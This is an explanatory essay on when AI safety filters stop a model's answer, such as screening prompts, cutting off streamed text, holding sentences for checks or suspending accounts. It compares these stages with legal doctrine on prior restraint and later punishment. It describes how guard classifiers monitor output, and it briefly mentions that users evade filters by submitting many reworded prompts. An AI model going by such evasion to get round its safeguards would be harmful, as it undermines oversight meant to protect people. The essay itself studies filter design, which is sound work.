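# Prior Restraint and After-the-Fact Enforcement in AI Safety Filters: Screening Prompts, Interrupting Answers and Reviewing Outputs

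## The points at which a model's answer can be stopped

An AI safety filter is a program that a company runs beside a language model to catch harmful exchanges, such as a request for help in making a weapon. Developers train most models to refuse such requests, but filters are still needed because users find ways round the training and innocent questions sometimes lead to harmful answers. A filter can act on the user's message before the model writes anything, cut the answer off partway, hold text back until it passes a check, or step in after the user has read it. The timing matters because the available evidence and the harm that a block can still prevent both change as the answer gets longer. Courts and legal scholars have long argued over a similar choice, between stopping a publication and punishing it afterwards.

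### Tokens, scores and thresholds

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The model takes the user's prompt, produces one token, adds it to the text so far and produces the next from the lengthened text, until the answer ends. A filter that checks an answer partway through can therefore inspect only the tokens produced so far.

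A service can wait until the model finishes and then send the whole answer at once, as OpenAI does by default for developers who call its models from their own programs. Chat products usually stream the answer instead, showing it piece by piece as the model generates it, so the user can start reading almost immediately.

A filter uses a guard classifier to score text for prohibited content. The classifier is either a model separate from the main one or a small probe that reads the main model's internal state. Some guard classifiers take only the prompt and some only the answer. An exchange classifier takes the answer together with the prompt that produced it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on a classifier for streamed answers, points out that "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmless or dangerous depending on what the user asked for.

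The classifier's output is a score, often a probability between 0 and 1, and the operator sets a threshold at which the filter acts. For a streamed answer the simplest rule is to stop at the first token $t$ whose score $p_t$ reaches the threshold $\tau$:

$$t^* = \min\{t : p_t \ge \tau\}$$

A single score can jump by accident, so designers adjust the rule for stopping an answer. Lenin and colleagues stop it if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, stop it at the *k*th token that their classifier marks as harmful, and the service chooses *k*. Other filters grade content by severity, and those in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* use four levels, from safe to high.

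The meaning of the score also varies between classifiers. Lenin and colleagues' classifier estimates whether the answer *so far* is unsafe. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that the AI company Anthropic built against questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained their classifier to predict from the opening of an answer whether the *whole* answer would be harmful, so its score can justify a stop before any harmful text has appeared.

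At any threshold, the filter blocks some harmless content (false positives) and lets some harmful content through (misses, or false negatives). A high rate of false positives is called over-blocking. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless content, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, an operator needs a better classifier or more text for it to judge. When harmful exchanges are rare, even a low false-positive rate can block more harmless exchanges than harmful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 exchanges in every 100,000 are harmful, and that a classifier misses 5% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful exchanges and 999 harmless ones.

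Streaming adds timing errors. Lenin and colleagues describe two kinds. A filter may stop an answer at its opening when the answer would have stayed harmless, or stop a harmful answer only after the user has seen the harmful part. The exposure window measures this second error as the amount of text a user can read between the start of harmful content and the intervention. If the harm begins at character $h$ and the user has received the text up to character $d$ when the filter takes effect, the window is $d-h$ characters, or zero if $d$ is no greater than $h$. If the filter misses the harmful content entirely, the window includes all of the harmful text.

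Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes, the faster of which guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violating text, or around 250 tokens and a little under 200 words. That window can be useless against a slur, which fits into it many times over, but it can work quite well against a long laboratory procedure, which might get no further than its first steps.

### One chemistry question at every point

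A chemistry student might ask why a restricted pesticide is so poisonous to people and how manufacturers make it. The first question is ordinary toxicology. The second could be a request for a paragraph of industrial history or for a recipe. Under the written rules that Sharma and colleagues give their classifiers, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, but purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production is not. The student's request is close to the line between the two, and its wording does not show which side it falls on.

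With input screening, the service judges the prompt before the model generates anything, so a block prevents all of the harmful text. The classifier has the student's words and perhaps the earlier conversation. In *PGuard* (2026), whose classifier reads the main model's internal state, the verdict on the prompt is ready before the answer begins. But nobody can tell at this stage whether the model would have given a lecture on nerve enzymes or a synthesis route, so a block could also deny the student a harmless lecture. *PGuard* has separate thresholds for prompts and answers, so a service could pass doubtful prompts and watch the answers more closely. It could also send flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them.

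Some attempts to get harmful answers can be detected only from the prompt. A user can ask the model to reply in a code, for example, and the reply will look harmless if it is checked without the prompt. Sharma and colleagues therefore train their prompt classifier to block such requests.

Suppose the student's prompt passes. The model writes two paragraphs on how the compound affects the nerves, and the student reads them as they arrive. The next sentence begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". Lenin and colleagues use these words to show how ambiguous an unfinished answer can be, since a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure could follow. An exchange classifier now has the prompt and everything up to "need", and the student receives the same text at almost the same time.

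A streaming interruption here prevents the rest of the answer but leaves the student with the two paragraphs already shown. If the continuation would have been an overview, the student is left with a broken sentence and doesn't know why. If the filter waits two more sentences to be sure and the text is a procedure, the student has its first steps. Sharma and colleagues note that the service cannot retract the stop, and because the model never writes the remainder, nobody finds out whether it would have been harmless. Under Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a developer also has to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the stop, or clear the history, before continuing the conversation.

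The service can avoid showing fragments by holding each sentence until the classifier has checked it. This is a form of hold-and-release, which means showing text only after it has passed a check. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects the model's tokens in a buffer until they form a sentence. The classifier then scores the answer up to that point while the model writes the next sentence, and the screen shows only sentences that have passed. The student would read the two paragraphs a sentence at a time, slightly late. The classifier would check the whole sentence that starts "To synthesise", and the student would see it only if it passed. The service can discard that sentence but not the ones before it, which matters when harm builds up gradually. If each step of a procedure looks bland and only the fifth reveals the pattern, the first four are already on the screen. Commercial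 services apply the same principle to larger or smaller chunks, as in the default mode described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

Holding the whole answer removes that gap. The classifier checks the complete text with its prompt before the student sees anything, so it has all the evidence that one exchange can offer. If "you would first need" leads to "an industrial plant and a government licence", the classifier has those words too. The service can still release, suppress or replace the answer. However, the student looks at an empty screen while the model writes and the classifier runs, and a false positive now removes the entire answer, including the two useful paragraphs. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends full holding where assurance matters most, and streaming with checks alongside where the risk is low and speed matters.

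A service that wants to judge complete answers without the wait has one other course, which Li and colleagues set against the delay: stream the text at once and withdraw it if the verdict is bad. The classifier again has everything, but by now so does the student, who may have copied it. Withdrawal can clear the screen and keep the text away from anyone who opens the conversation later. It cannot undo the reading. Chatbots have done this in view of their users, sometimes with a finished answer, as when DeepSeek's chatbot deleted a 662-word analysis of Taiwan's status that DW had asked for, and sometimes after breaking off in mid-sentence, as in 404 Media's *Microsoft’s AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes*. (The deletion on Taiwan is political censorship and not a safety measure, but the mechanism is the same.)

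Last, the company can act on the account, hours or weeks afterwards, by warning the student, suspending the account or referring the case to someone else. Like withdrawal, this is after-delivery enforcement. A human or automatic reviewer can consider more than the one exchange. The pesticide question looks quite different alongside a month of questions about precursors and suppliers than it does alongside a month of exam revision. It is too late to do anything about the answer, so the measure can only affect what the student does next. A mistake at this stage deprives the student of the whole service, and the company may not be able to reverse it. OpenAI, for example, can block an individual user of another company's application for suspicious chemical activity but cannot currently lift such a block.

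### Generation and delivery are separate clocks

Discussions of filters often contrast checks "before" with checks "after", but it is easy to lose track of whether the reference point is the model generating a token or the user receiving it. In plain streaming, the two happen almost together. A gap can arise even without a filter, since some models generate hidden reasoning tokens before the visible answer starts. A buffer creates a gap deliberately by holding back tokens the model has already generated.

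| Point of intervention | Generation | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the prompt | not begun | not begun |
| Cutting the stream | under way | under way, close behind |
| Holding each sentence | under way, about a sentence ahead | checked sentences only |
| Holding the whole answer | finished | not begun |
| Withdrawing shown text | finished or cut short | some or all of the text |
| Acting on the account | finished or cut short | over, whatever arrived |

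A filter can check an answer after the model has finished generating it but before the user sees any of it. This check has as much evidence as a later one and can prevent as much harm as an earlier one, because the classifier's evidence grows as the model generates the answer, while the harm that a block can still prevent shrinks as the user receives it. The user has to wait during the delay between generation and delivery.

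An operator choosing among these points has to balance the harm the filter prevents, the harmless use it blocks, and the coherence and speed of the answer. A lower threshold prevents more harm but blocks more harmless use. Holding the answer longer can prevent more harm and block less harmless use, because the classifier has more text to judge before anyone reads it, but it delays every user, including the great majority who asked nothing doubtful. Streaming the answer and cutting it off when necessary avoids most of that delay, but some harmful text reaches the user first and some answers end mid-sentence.

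Prior restraint is a legal measure that stops expression before publication, such as a licence requirement or an injunction. Subsequent punishment is a legal penalty that follows publication, such as a fine, damages or imprisonment. Both terms are defined relative to publication, and the equivalent for a model's answer is delivery to the student. A filter that suppresses a finished answer before the student sees it therefore corresponds to prior restraint, even though the model has already written every word.

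## What courts and legal scholars say about restraint before publication and punishment after it

English governments first drew the line between restraint and punishment to control the printing press. Meyerson's *The Neglected History of the Prior Restraint Doctrine* (2001) recounts how a church court in 1526 summoned the printer Thomas Berthelet over a bishop's sermon in favour of burning heretical books. Berthelet had printed the sermon before the bishop approved it, though nobody objected to the text. Under licensing, the offence is always publishing without permission, so the prosecutor never has to show that the work did any harm.

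Henry VIII extended licensing to all books in 1538, and in 1546 he gave licensers two days to decide on each one so that printers would not wait indefinitely. *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (Emerson, 1955) describes the Licensing Act of 1662, which required printers to register their presses, allowed only twenty master printers, and let officials search houses for suspect books. John Milton had already objected in *Areopagitica* (1644) that licensing suppressed books before anyone could read them, but he accepted that the state could imprison printers whose published work proved seditious.

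The House of Commons let the Act expire in 1695, mostly for practical reasons. Licensers took bribes, scurrilous books appeared anyway, and the Act banned "offensive" works without defining the term. Prosecutions for seditious libel (criminal criticism of the government) continued, and Emerson notes that they became more frequent and more severe. In the 1760s, the jurist William Blackstone summarized the resulting law, writing that liberty of the press meant "laying no previous restraints upon publications" and that anyone who published something illegal "must take the consequence of his own temerity".

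On that view, a government could punish speech as much as it liked after publication. The Sedition Act of 1798 punished false and malicious writings against the United States government with up to two years in prison. A congressional committee defended the Act by arguing that the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech and a free press, secured only a right to publish without previous restraint. James Madison, who had drafted the amendment, called this distinction a mockery. Mayton (1982), in *Toward a Theory of First Amendment Process*, treats the episode as a warning about the whole doctrine. The Supreme Court did not settle until the twentieth century that the First Amendment also limits punishment.

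### *Near v. Minnesota*

Modern American doctrine starts with the Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A 1925 Minnesota law allowed a judge to shut down, as a public nuisance, any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper. *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis weekly, ran nine issues in autumn 1927 claiming that a Jewish gangster controlled the city's gambling and bootlegging and that the police chief took part in graft. The chief stopped vendors from selling the paper, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Near v. Minnesota*. The county attorney, whom the paper had accused of failing to act, then sued to close it.

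The burden of proof was on the publisher, who had to show that what he printed was true and that he had published it with good motives and for justifiable ends. The judge permanently banned him from producing any newspaper of that description, on pain of a fine of up to $1,000 or up to a year in jail.

The Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes looked at how the law worked in practice. A publisher under such an order who wanted to criticise officials again would have to satisfy the judge about the new issue, which Hughes called "of the essence of censorship". The officials could still sue for libel. Pierce Butler, writing for the dissenters, answered that this was nothing like licensing, because nobody had to approve the paper in advance and the state had acted only after nine issues. Emerson thought Butler's argument was good in theory,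 but pointed out that in practice one judge could jail the publisher without a jury for breaking a very vague order, so any careful publisher would clear doubtful articles with the judge first.

Hughes also said the protection had limits. In wartime a government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of soldiers, and he added exceptions for obscenity and for incitement to violence or to the forcible overthrow of the government. Emerson found the wartime exception persuasive, but not the others. Opponents of the old licensing laws had plainly objected to the suppression of seditious books, so there was no historical reason to exclude sedition from the protection. Hughes relied mainly on *Schenck v. United States* (1919), an appeal against a criminal conviction that did not involve prior restraint.

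### What the later cases added

In *Kingsley Books v. Brown* (1957) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an injunction, again by five votes to four. A New York law let a city's legal officer seek an order against obscene books, and it entitled the bookseller to a very quick trial and a decision within two days after the trial ended. The case concerned *Nights of Horror*, a series of booklets that had been on sale for several weeks. The trial judge banned the booklets in front of him but refused to ban later issues he had not seen.

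Felix Frankfurter's majority opinion compared this order with the sentence in a California obscenity case that the Court decided the same day. That defendant received a $500 fine, sixty days in jail and two years' probation on condition that he did not break the obscenity law again. The New York booksellers lost the right to sell particular booklets, which Frankfurter considered the narrower restraint. He wrote that the phrase "prior restraint" could not serve as "a talismanic test" and that judges had to ask how a law operated. William Douglas objected in dissent that a judge could issue the temporary order before any hearing. Chief Justice Earl Warren objected that the law judged the book itself and ignored how the seller had used it.

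A state can also suppress books without issuing an order. The Rhode Island Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth told a book distributor, Silverstein, which of his titles it considered obscene and that it might recommend prosecution. He withdrew them. Rhode Island argued that it had seized and banned nothing, but in *Bantam Books, Inc., v. Sullivan* (1963) the U.S. Supreme Court found that the commission had deliberately set out to suppress the books and had succeeded. The Court condemned this as informal censorship, by a vote of 8–1 according to Middle Tennessee State University. Threats from an official therefore count as prior restraint even when the only legal action they could lead to is a later prosecution.

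The U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned ordinary licensing. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. An exhibitor showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without doing so, and the state convicted him, although it admitted that he would have received a licence if he had asked. The Court did not forbid film licensing altogether. It held that a state could require films in advance only with these safeguards:

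1. The censor has to prove that the film falls outside constitutional protection. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it falls inside.
2. Within a short period fixed by law, the censor must either license the film or go to court. Only a judge who has heard both sides can impose a final ban.
3. Any restraint before the judge rules may only preserve the existing position, and only for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
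4. The court must reach its final decision promptly, since even a mistaken and temporary refusal can discourage an exhibitor from going on.

Maryland's system met none of the requirements. The board had no deadline, and the exhibitor had to start the court case. In the one reported case that gave times, the first ruling took four months and vindication on appeal took six. The Court worried that a distributor who could show the film freely in most other states would not bother to fight, so the censor's decision would become final without a judge reviewing it.

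In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing a classified Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, known as the Pentagon Papers, and the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing it. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the government had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying such a restraint. The unsigned opinion is very short, and Teaching American History's *New York Times Co. v. United States* counts six concurring opinions and three dissents besides, so it is hard to say what would have met the burden. John Harlan, dissenting, complained that the Court had been "almost irresponsibly feverish". Byron White voted for the newspapers but wrote that he would have no difficulty upholding criminal convictions on facts too weak for an injunction, which meant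 that a newspaper could win the right to publish and still face prison for publishing.

In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the Supreme Court considered whether a judge could restrain the press to protect a defendant's right to a fair trial. A man faced trial for murdering six members of a family in a small town, and a judge ordered the press not to report his confessions or other facts that strongly implicated him. The Court unanimously rejected the order. Chief Justice Warren Burger asked how much publicity there would be, whether milder measures such as moving the trial or questioning jurors closely would protect the defendant, and whether a ban would work in a town already full of rumours. These questions gave trial judges a practical way to decide whether a prior restraint met the heavy burden of justification.

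*Alexander v. United States* (1993) limited what counts as a prior restraint. A jury convicted Ferris Alexander, who owned a chain of sex shops and cinemas in Minnesota, over seven obscene magazines and videotapes. The government then used racketeering law to confiscate his business, including a large stock of books and films that no court had found obscene. The Supreme Court defined a prior restraint as an order that forbids particular communications before they take place. It classed the confiscation as punishment for past crimes, because Alexander could still open another shop and sell anything lawful. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that the confiscation also removed protected expression. He had a point, since Alexander lost far more lawful material than the booksellers in *Kingsley*, where the injunction covered only the booklets found obscene.

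### Why restraint might do more damage than punishment

Emerson assembled most of the standard arguments that prior restraint is worse than punishment after publication. He was thinking mainly of licensing by officials, and some of his arguments apply much better than others to court orders.

First, licensing covers more speech than prosecution does. A licenser examines everything in a field, including routine and harmless work, while a prosecutor looks only at what comes to his notice, through a complaint or otherwise. Officials therefore make many more decisions under licensing, and more of them go against the speaker. An injunction is narrower than licensing. It binds the people it names and, if the judge has drafted it properly, covers only the works it names.

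A licenser can also suppress a work easily, whereas a prosecutor needs staff, time and evidence, has to meet a stricter standard of proof, and may hesitate because a trial disgraces the accused. Under licensing, the person who wants to speak has to start the court case. The rules in *Freedman* shift that burden to the censor, although the film still can't be shown in the meantime.

Censors also have an incentive to suppress, because a censor who finds nothing to suppress has little to show for his work. As William Brennan wrote in *Freedman*, the censor's business is to censor. He pointed out that Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only three such cases and exhibitors presumably appealed when they expected to win. Mayton describes a Memphis censor who banned films showing train robberies,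 apparently because he had been through one in his youth. A judge who hears all kinds of cases has less reason to favour suppression. Prosecutors share some of the censor's incentives, as Emerson admits, but they seldom concentrate on speech alone.

Deciding before publication also requires predicting its effects. In the Nebraska case, Burger wrote that the trial judge could only speculate about how news reports would affect jurors. Mayton, who generally favours injunctions, concedes that judges may have to guess, but replies that they can often read the text in advance and that much of it may already be in print. This seems right when the problem is what a book contains, but it helps much less when the harm depends on how an audience will react.

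If a state punishes someone for a pamphlet after publication, people have already read it and can judge whether the punishment was fair. If a censor blocks the pamphlet beforehand, they may never learn that it existed or why the censor objected. Even a temporary ban can make a news story worthless or ruin a film's opening. Emerson thought secrecy made discrimination and other abuses more likely, but he acknowledged that an open trial can also spread an obscene book much further than its publisher could.

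The last argument applies to injunctions and hardly at all to licensing. Someone accused under a criminal law can argue in defence that the law is unconstitutional. Under what American lawyers call the collateral bar rule, someone who disobeys a court order generally cannot use that defence, and should have asked a court to lift the order first. Because of this rule, the Supreme Court reached opposite results in two cases about the same civil rights march, held in Birmingham, Alabama, on Good Friday 1963. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), it upheld the punishment of ministers who had marched in defiance of an injunction. Two years later, in *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham*, it overturned a conviction for marching without a permit, because the permit law was unconstitutional and the marchers had been free to ignore it.

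| | Licensing | Injunction | Criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials examine | Everything in the field | Particular speakers or works | What prosecutors select |
| Who has to act first | The speaker | The state | The state |
| Who decides before publication | An official | A judge | The speaker |
| Can the public see the work first? | No | Sometimes | Yes, unless fear stops the speaker |
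| Is the rule's invalidity a defence? | Yes | Usually not | Yes |

The term "prior restraint" thus covers two quite different devices, licensing and injunctions. Licensing is broad and takes the state little effort to operate, while an injunction is narrow and takes a lot. A speaker can defy an invalid licensing law and win in court, but has to obey an injunction.

### Doubts about the category

Emerson conceded that a repressive state which enforced severe penalties ruthlessly could obstruct lawful speech more than a censor would. He also considered the argument that licensing lets publishers find out what the law permits without risking jail. Some publishers preferred it for that reason, and the film and comic-book industries had set up private censorship partly to get the same benefit. He answered that a rule suited to cautious publishers leaves out bolder ones who would have taken the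 risk, and that society loses what they would have said. He still favoured a general rule against prior restraint because judges cannot compare the damage done by restraint and by punishment afresh in every case. That defence depends on his being right that prior restraint usually does more damage.

In *Rethinking Prior Restraint* (1983), John Jeffries argued for abandoning prior restraint as a category. He thought licensing deserves suspicion because it gives officials loosely defined power over lawful speech, but courts can attack that directly as overbreadth (a law's reach into speech that the state has no right to restrict). An injunction does not have this fault when a judge has examined the particular speech. Calling it a prior restraint transfers the suspicion of licensing to a procedure that may not deserve it, and distracts judges from asking whether the Constitution protects the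 speech. The Pentagon Papers case partly supports him. The newspapers won because the government had failed to justify an injunction, and the case left open whether the government could prosecute them.

Jeffries has to play down the collateral bar rule. The rule is not a necessary feature of injunctions, since a state could abolish it and keep them. But where courts apply it, a speaker under an invalid injunction is much worse off than one under an invalid criminal law, so the difference between the two is substantive.

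Meyerson thinks the category of prior restraint is worth saving and that its real problem is the lack of a definition, which *Near* never supplied. He starts from the order in which the branches of government normally act: the legislature passes a general rule, someone speaks, the executive brings a case, and a court decides it. Under his definition, a prior restraint occurs when an official or a judge may take notice of specific expression that someone intends to communicate but has not yet communicated. In the rare cases where the Constitution allows regulation at that stage, a prior restraint also occurs if the executive makes the final decision or if the court starts enforcement itself.

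This definition explains much about these cases. The order in *Near* covered newspapers that nobody had written yet, while the one in *Kingsley* covered booklets already on sale. The Maryland board's decisions were final in practice, so the Court required a judge's decision. But the definition does not show that injunctions do more harm than penalties, and it depends on separate branches of government, which a company running a software filter lacks.

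### Whether punishment chills and restraint freezes

The law professor Alexander Bickel, who represented the *New York Times* in the Pentagon Papers case, wrote that a criminal statute "chills" speech while a prior restraint "freezes" it. Someone who breaks a statute by publishing may escape prosecution or persuade a jury to acquit, but someone who defies an injunction can expect prompt punishment for contempt of court. Chief Justice Burger repeated the comparison in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart*, adding that the freeze lasts at least for a time.

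Mayton accepts that an injunction freezes speech, but thinks the chilling effect of later punishment can suppress more speech because it affects many more people. He argues that laws against speech are unavoidably vague because they usually depend on how words affect a listener's mind, not on a physical act that witnesses can describe. People who want to avoid trouble therefore hold back even speech that the law would have protected, and since they never publish it, no judge gets the chance to tell them so.

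A little arithmetic shows how this catches lawful work. Suppose a bookseller expects to earn $b$ from a title and faces a probability $p$ of prosecution. A defence would cost him $L$, and if prosecuted he has a probability $c$ of a conviction that would cost him a further $S$. Even if he is indifferent to risk, he will drop the title when

$$b < p(L + cS)$$

If the book is lawful and the courts are certain to say so, $c$ is zero, but the bookseller still drops it when $b < pL$. With invented figures, a $200 profit does not justify a one-in-fifty chance of a $20,000 legal bill, because the expected cost is $400. A cautious bookseller may drop the book even when the expected cost is below the profit, and Mayton adds that he can easily fill the shelf with something safer.

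An injunction spares the bookseller this calculation until the state takes a particular book to court. The judge can then reject the state's case before the bookseller has risked a penalty. Frankfurter had made the same point in *Kingsley*. Mayton expects the state to ask for fewer bans because it has to pay for a hearing each time. He predicts that when it wants to suppress speech on a large scale, it will choose criminal penalties, which make people censor themselves at very little public expense.

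His evidence consists of cases and anecdotes. In Atlanta, a district attorney prosecuted distributors of magazines, books and films until they agreed to withdraw what he disliked in return for the dismissal of about forty cases. In New York in the 1920s, theatre owners would withdraw a play at the hint of a prosecution, because they could lose the season if they were closed down. The producers of one play asked a court to rule on it in advance, which suggests that they feared a hearing less than the uncertainty. These examples show that the threat of punishment can suppress a great deal, but not how much it suppresses overall, because people who decide not to publish leave no record.

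Another problem with Mayton's comparison is that a state can usually use both injunctions and criminal penalties. The New York law in *Kingsley* supplemented the criminal law on obscenity, so a bookseller had to worry about both. Mayton's argument works for a legislature that would give up prosecution in exchange for injunctions, or at least wait for a civil ruling before prosecuting anyone. Where the old penalties stay in force, an injunction adds a direct ban on speech to the deterrent effect those penalties already have.

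Temporary orders weaken Mayton's case further. Much of the advantage he sees in injunctions depends on a full hearing, but a judge may issue a temporary order after a hurried one. Under the collateral bar rule, courts can then punish a speaker for disobeying the order before any court has properly decided whether the speech was lawful. Mayton accepts this criticism but answers that the Supreme Court has limited how long such orders may last and has required a hearing with both sides present for at least some of them, which reduces the problem without removing it.

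The Pentagon Papers case offers evidence for both men. The *New York Times* announced that it would not be bound by an ambiguous espionage law but would obey an injunction, as Bickel's comparison predicts for a single publisher, and it suspended publication of the documents for fifteen days. But the orders bound only the newspapers named in them, and the documents reached some twenty others. Bickel seems right about the force of an order against one speaker, but that does not settle how much speech a whole society loses. Meyerson thinks nobody can calculate this, because there is no way to measure a weak threat to many people against a strong threat to a few. He would oppose both and, if he had to choose, keep the historical rule against prior restraint.

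### Harm that a later penalty cannot undo

The argument for restraint is much stronger when publication would cause grave harm that no later penalty could repair, such as the sinking of a troopship. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Brennan would have allowed an injunction against publishing information that would set off a nuclear holocaust, and Justice Stewart asked whether disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people. Under both tests, the government has to show that the harm would be grave and that publication would soon cause it.

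In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how to make a hydrogen bomb, because he thought it was dangerous enough to justify stopping publication. Mayton observes that going to court after publication would have done the government little good. But the government abandoned the case once several other publishers had obtained the article, because it could not keep up a separate lawsuit against each of them. An injunction can prevent irreversible harm only while few people have the information, and the same limit applies to secrets whose disclosure would do much less damage.

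The European Court of Human Rights allows prior restraints more readily than American courts do. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression, does not forbid them outright. But in *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the court said that their dangers call for the most careful scrutiny, especially for the press, because news can lose its value after even a short delay.

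English courts had temporarily barred the two newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. By fourteen votes to ten, the European judges accepted the ban up to 30 July 1987, while the courts were still trying to keep the material confidential until trial. They unanimously found that continuing it after that date violated Article 10. The book had gone on sale in the United States two weeks earlier, so the material was no longer secret.

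## How well the legal arguments fit automated filters

The First Amendment binds governments, so an American user has no First Amendment claim against an AI company that blocks an answer on its own initiative, whether the company blocked the prompt or cut off the last sentence of the answer. The doctrine of prior restraint may still offer good reasons for intervening at one stage rather than another. But courts and scholars developed those reasons for printers, cinemas and newspapers, and some of them fail when software does the censoring and the audience is one person.

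### What each intervention corresponds to in law

Meyerson's definition of prior restraint, which covers expression that someone intends to communicate but has not yet communicated, sorts most filters fairly easily. If the company stands in for the official, and delivery to the user counts as communication, the interventions line up like this:

| Intervention | Legal counterpart | Nearest comparison |
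|---|---|---|
| Input screening | Prior restraint on an answer that does not exist yet | The order in *Near* against future issues |
| Hold-and-release | Prior restraint on text already written | Maryland's film board |
| Streaming interruption | Prior restraint on the rest of the answer, none on the words already shown | A censor who stops the projector halfway through a film |
| Withdrawing shown text | A ban on further circulation | The order in *Kingsley* against booklets already on sale |
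| Warning or suspending the account | Subsequent punishment | A fine, or the confiscation in *Alexander* |
| Referring the case to the police | A first step towards punishment | A complaint to a prosecutor |

Input screening fits the definition of prior restraint least well. The user has already sent the prompt, so the company isn't restraining that. Nobody yet intends to communicate an answer either, because the model has not generated one and might have refused. Maryland's censors reviewed a film before banning it, but an input filter blocks an answer after reviewing only the request for it.

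When a filter interrupts a streaming answer, it blocks only text that the user has not yet seen. The interruption can look like a punishment because it follows words the user has already read, but the filter uses those words only as evidence, and the company imposes no penalty for them.

Suspending an account responds to past conduct, but it also stops every later exchange on the account, including harmless ones. The Supreme Court called the confiscation in *Alexander* a punishment partly because the owner could open another shop, and a suspended user can usually go to another company. If the main AI companies shared a list of banned users, that reasoning would no longer apply, and a suspension would be more like the order that closed *The Saturday Press*.

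### Who is speaking and who is censoring

In the court cases, a publisher wants to say something, the public might read it, and an official stands between them. The roles in a chat are less clear. The user is a speaker when writing the prompt, though only a machine receives it, and a reader when the answer arrives. Someone who asks a model to sharpen a letter to a newspaper is both a reader and a speaker, because the answer will become part of their own speech. A block deprives that person of some help with a letter they can still write. For the chemistry student, who only wants to read, a block is more like a librarian refusing to lend a book.

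The company's role is harder to classify, because it runs both the model that generates the text and the filter that stops it. A newspaper that drops its own article is editing itself, and few people would call that censorship. The comparison seems fair for a filter that a company adopts as its own policy, but it is much less convincing when a government wants the filter.

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has written about that situation for more than a decade. In *Old School/New School Speech Regulation*, Balkin (2014) calls criminal penalties, damages and injunctions aimed at individual speakers and publishers "old-school" regulation. "New-school" regulation works on the digital infrastructure that speakers depend on, such as search engines and payment systems. According to Tushnet's (2014) notes on Balkin's talk about the article, *HLR Free Speech Symposium*, Balkin presented the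 new techniques as variations on prior restraint and said governments use them alongside the old ones.

Balkin's *Free Speech Is a Triangle* puts states at one corner, infrastructure companies at the second and speakers at the third. When states press the companies to control the speakers, he calls the result digital prior restraint. His main worry is collateral censorship, in which a state holds a company responsible for other people's speech and the company blocks that speech to protect itself. Balkin was writing about internet platforms, but his argument extends naturally to guard classifiers. If officials threatened an AI company until it blocked a subject, the facts would resemble *Bantam Books*, and the First Amendment would matter again.

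A company that filters because it fears lawsuits falls between filtering on government orders and free editorial choice. No official has told it what to block, but it has a reason to block more than the law requires. It would pay damages for a harmful answer, while its users bear most of the loss when it blocks a harmless one.

The Constitution is unlikely to help users much. Balkin (2023), in *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment*, argues that private governance has become more central to speech and First Amendment law less so. Where the interests of digital companies and their users conflict, he expects the companies to be the main beneficiaries of First Amendment rights and to use those rights against regulation, including regulation meant to protect users' speech. AI companies could raise this objection to a law that made them justify each block, in which case the doctrine that protected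 publishers from censors would protect the companies that operate the filters.

### What survives of the case against licensing

Emerson's first complaint about licensing was its breadth, and Balkin's 2014 article also lists breadth first among six effects of prior restraint. Input screening is broad, but software can score every finished conversation about as easily as every prompt, so breadth no longer distinguishes screening beforehand from reviewing afterward. The two can still differ in how many flags lead to action. An automatic block applies to every flagged exchange, while a company that has people review accounts before suspending them can act only on as many as they have time to read.

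The argument that licensing makes suppression too easy has become stronger. Maryland's censors had to sit through the film. A classifier scores one more exchange for very little money, so the company has no reason to ration its blocks as a prosecutor rations trials. (It does pay in annoyed customers, which a film board did not have.)

The largest difference between filters and the historical cases is that delay matters far less. An exhibitor in Maryland could wait months for a ruling, whereas the chemistry student can rephrase the question in seconds or put it to another company's model, so most wrongful blocks do little harm.

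The same freedom helps people whom the filter was right to stop. They can submit a hundred slightly altered prompts in an afternoon and see which one gets through, which no exhibitor could do with a film board. It also hides mistakes. Like the film distributors that worried the Court in *Freedman*, a student who can go elsewhere is unlikely to complain about a wrongful block, so the developer loses evidence of the error. And switching services works only while other developers block different things. If every large developer blocked the same topics, the student would be wrongly blocked on all their services.

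The argument about the censor's incentives applies to the company that sets the filter's threshold. The classifier has no incentives of its own, although it can pick up the prejudices of the people who labelled its training examples. A single attack traced to the company's model could do the company enormous damage, whereas a blocked student seldom makes the news, so the company has reason to block too much. Competition pushes the other way, because users can switch to a competitor. I expect competition to be the stronger pressure on ordinary subjects, which have many paying users, and the weaker one on the most dangerous subjects, where few customers have a legitimate reason to ask.

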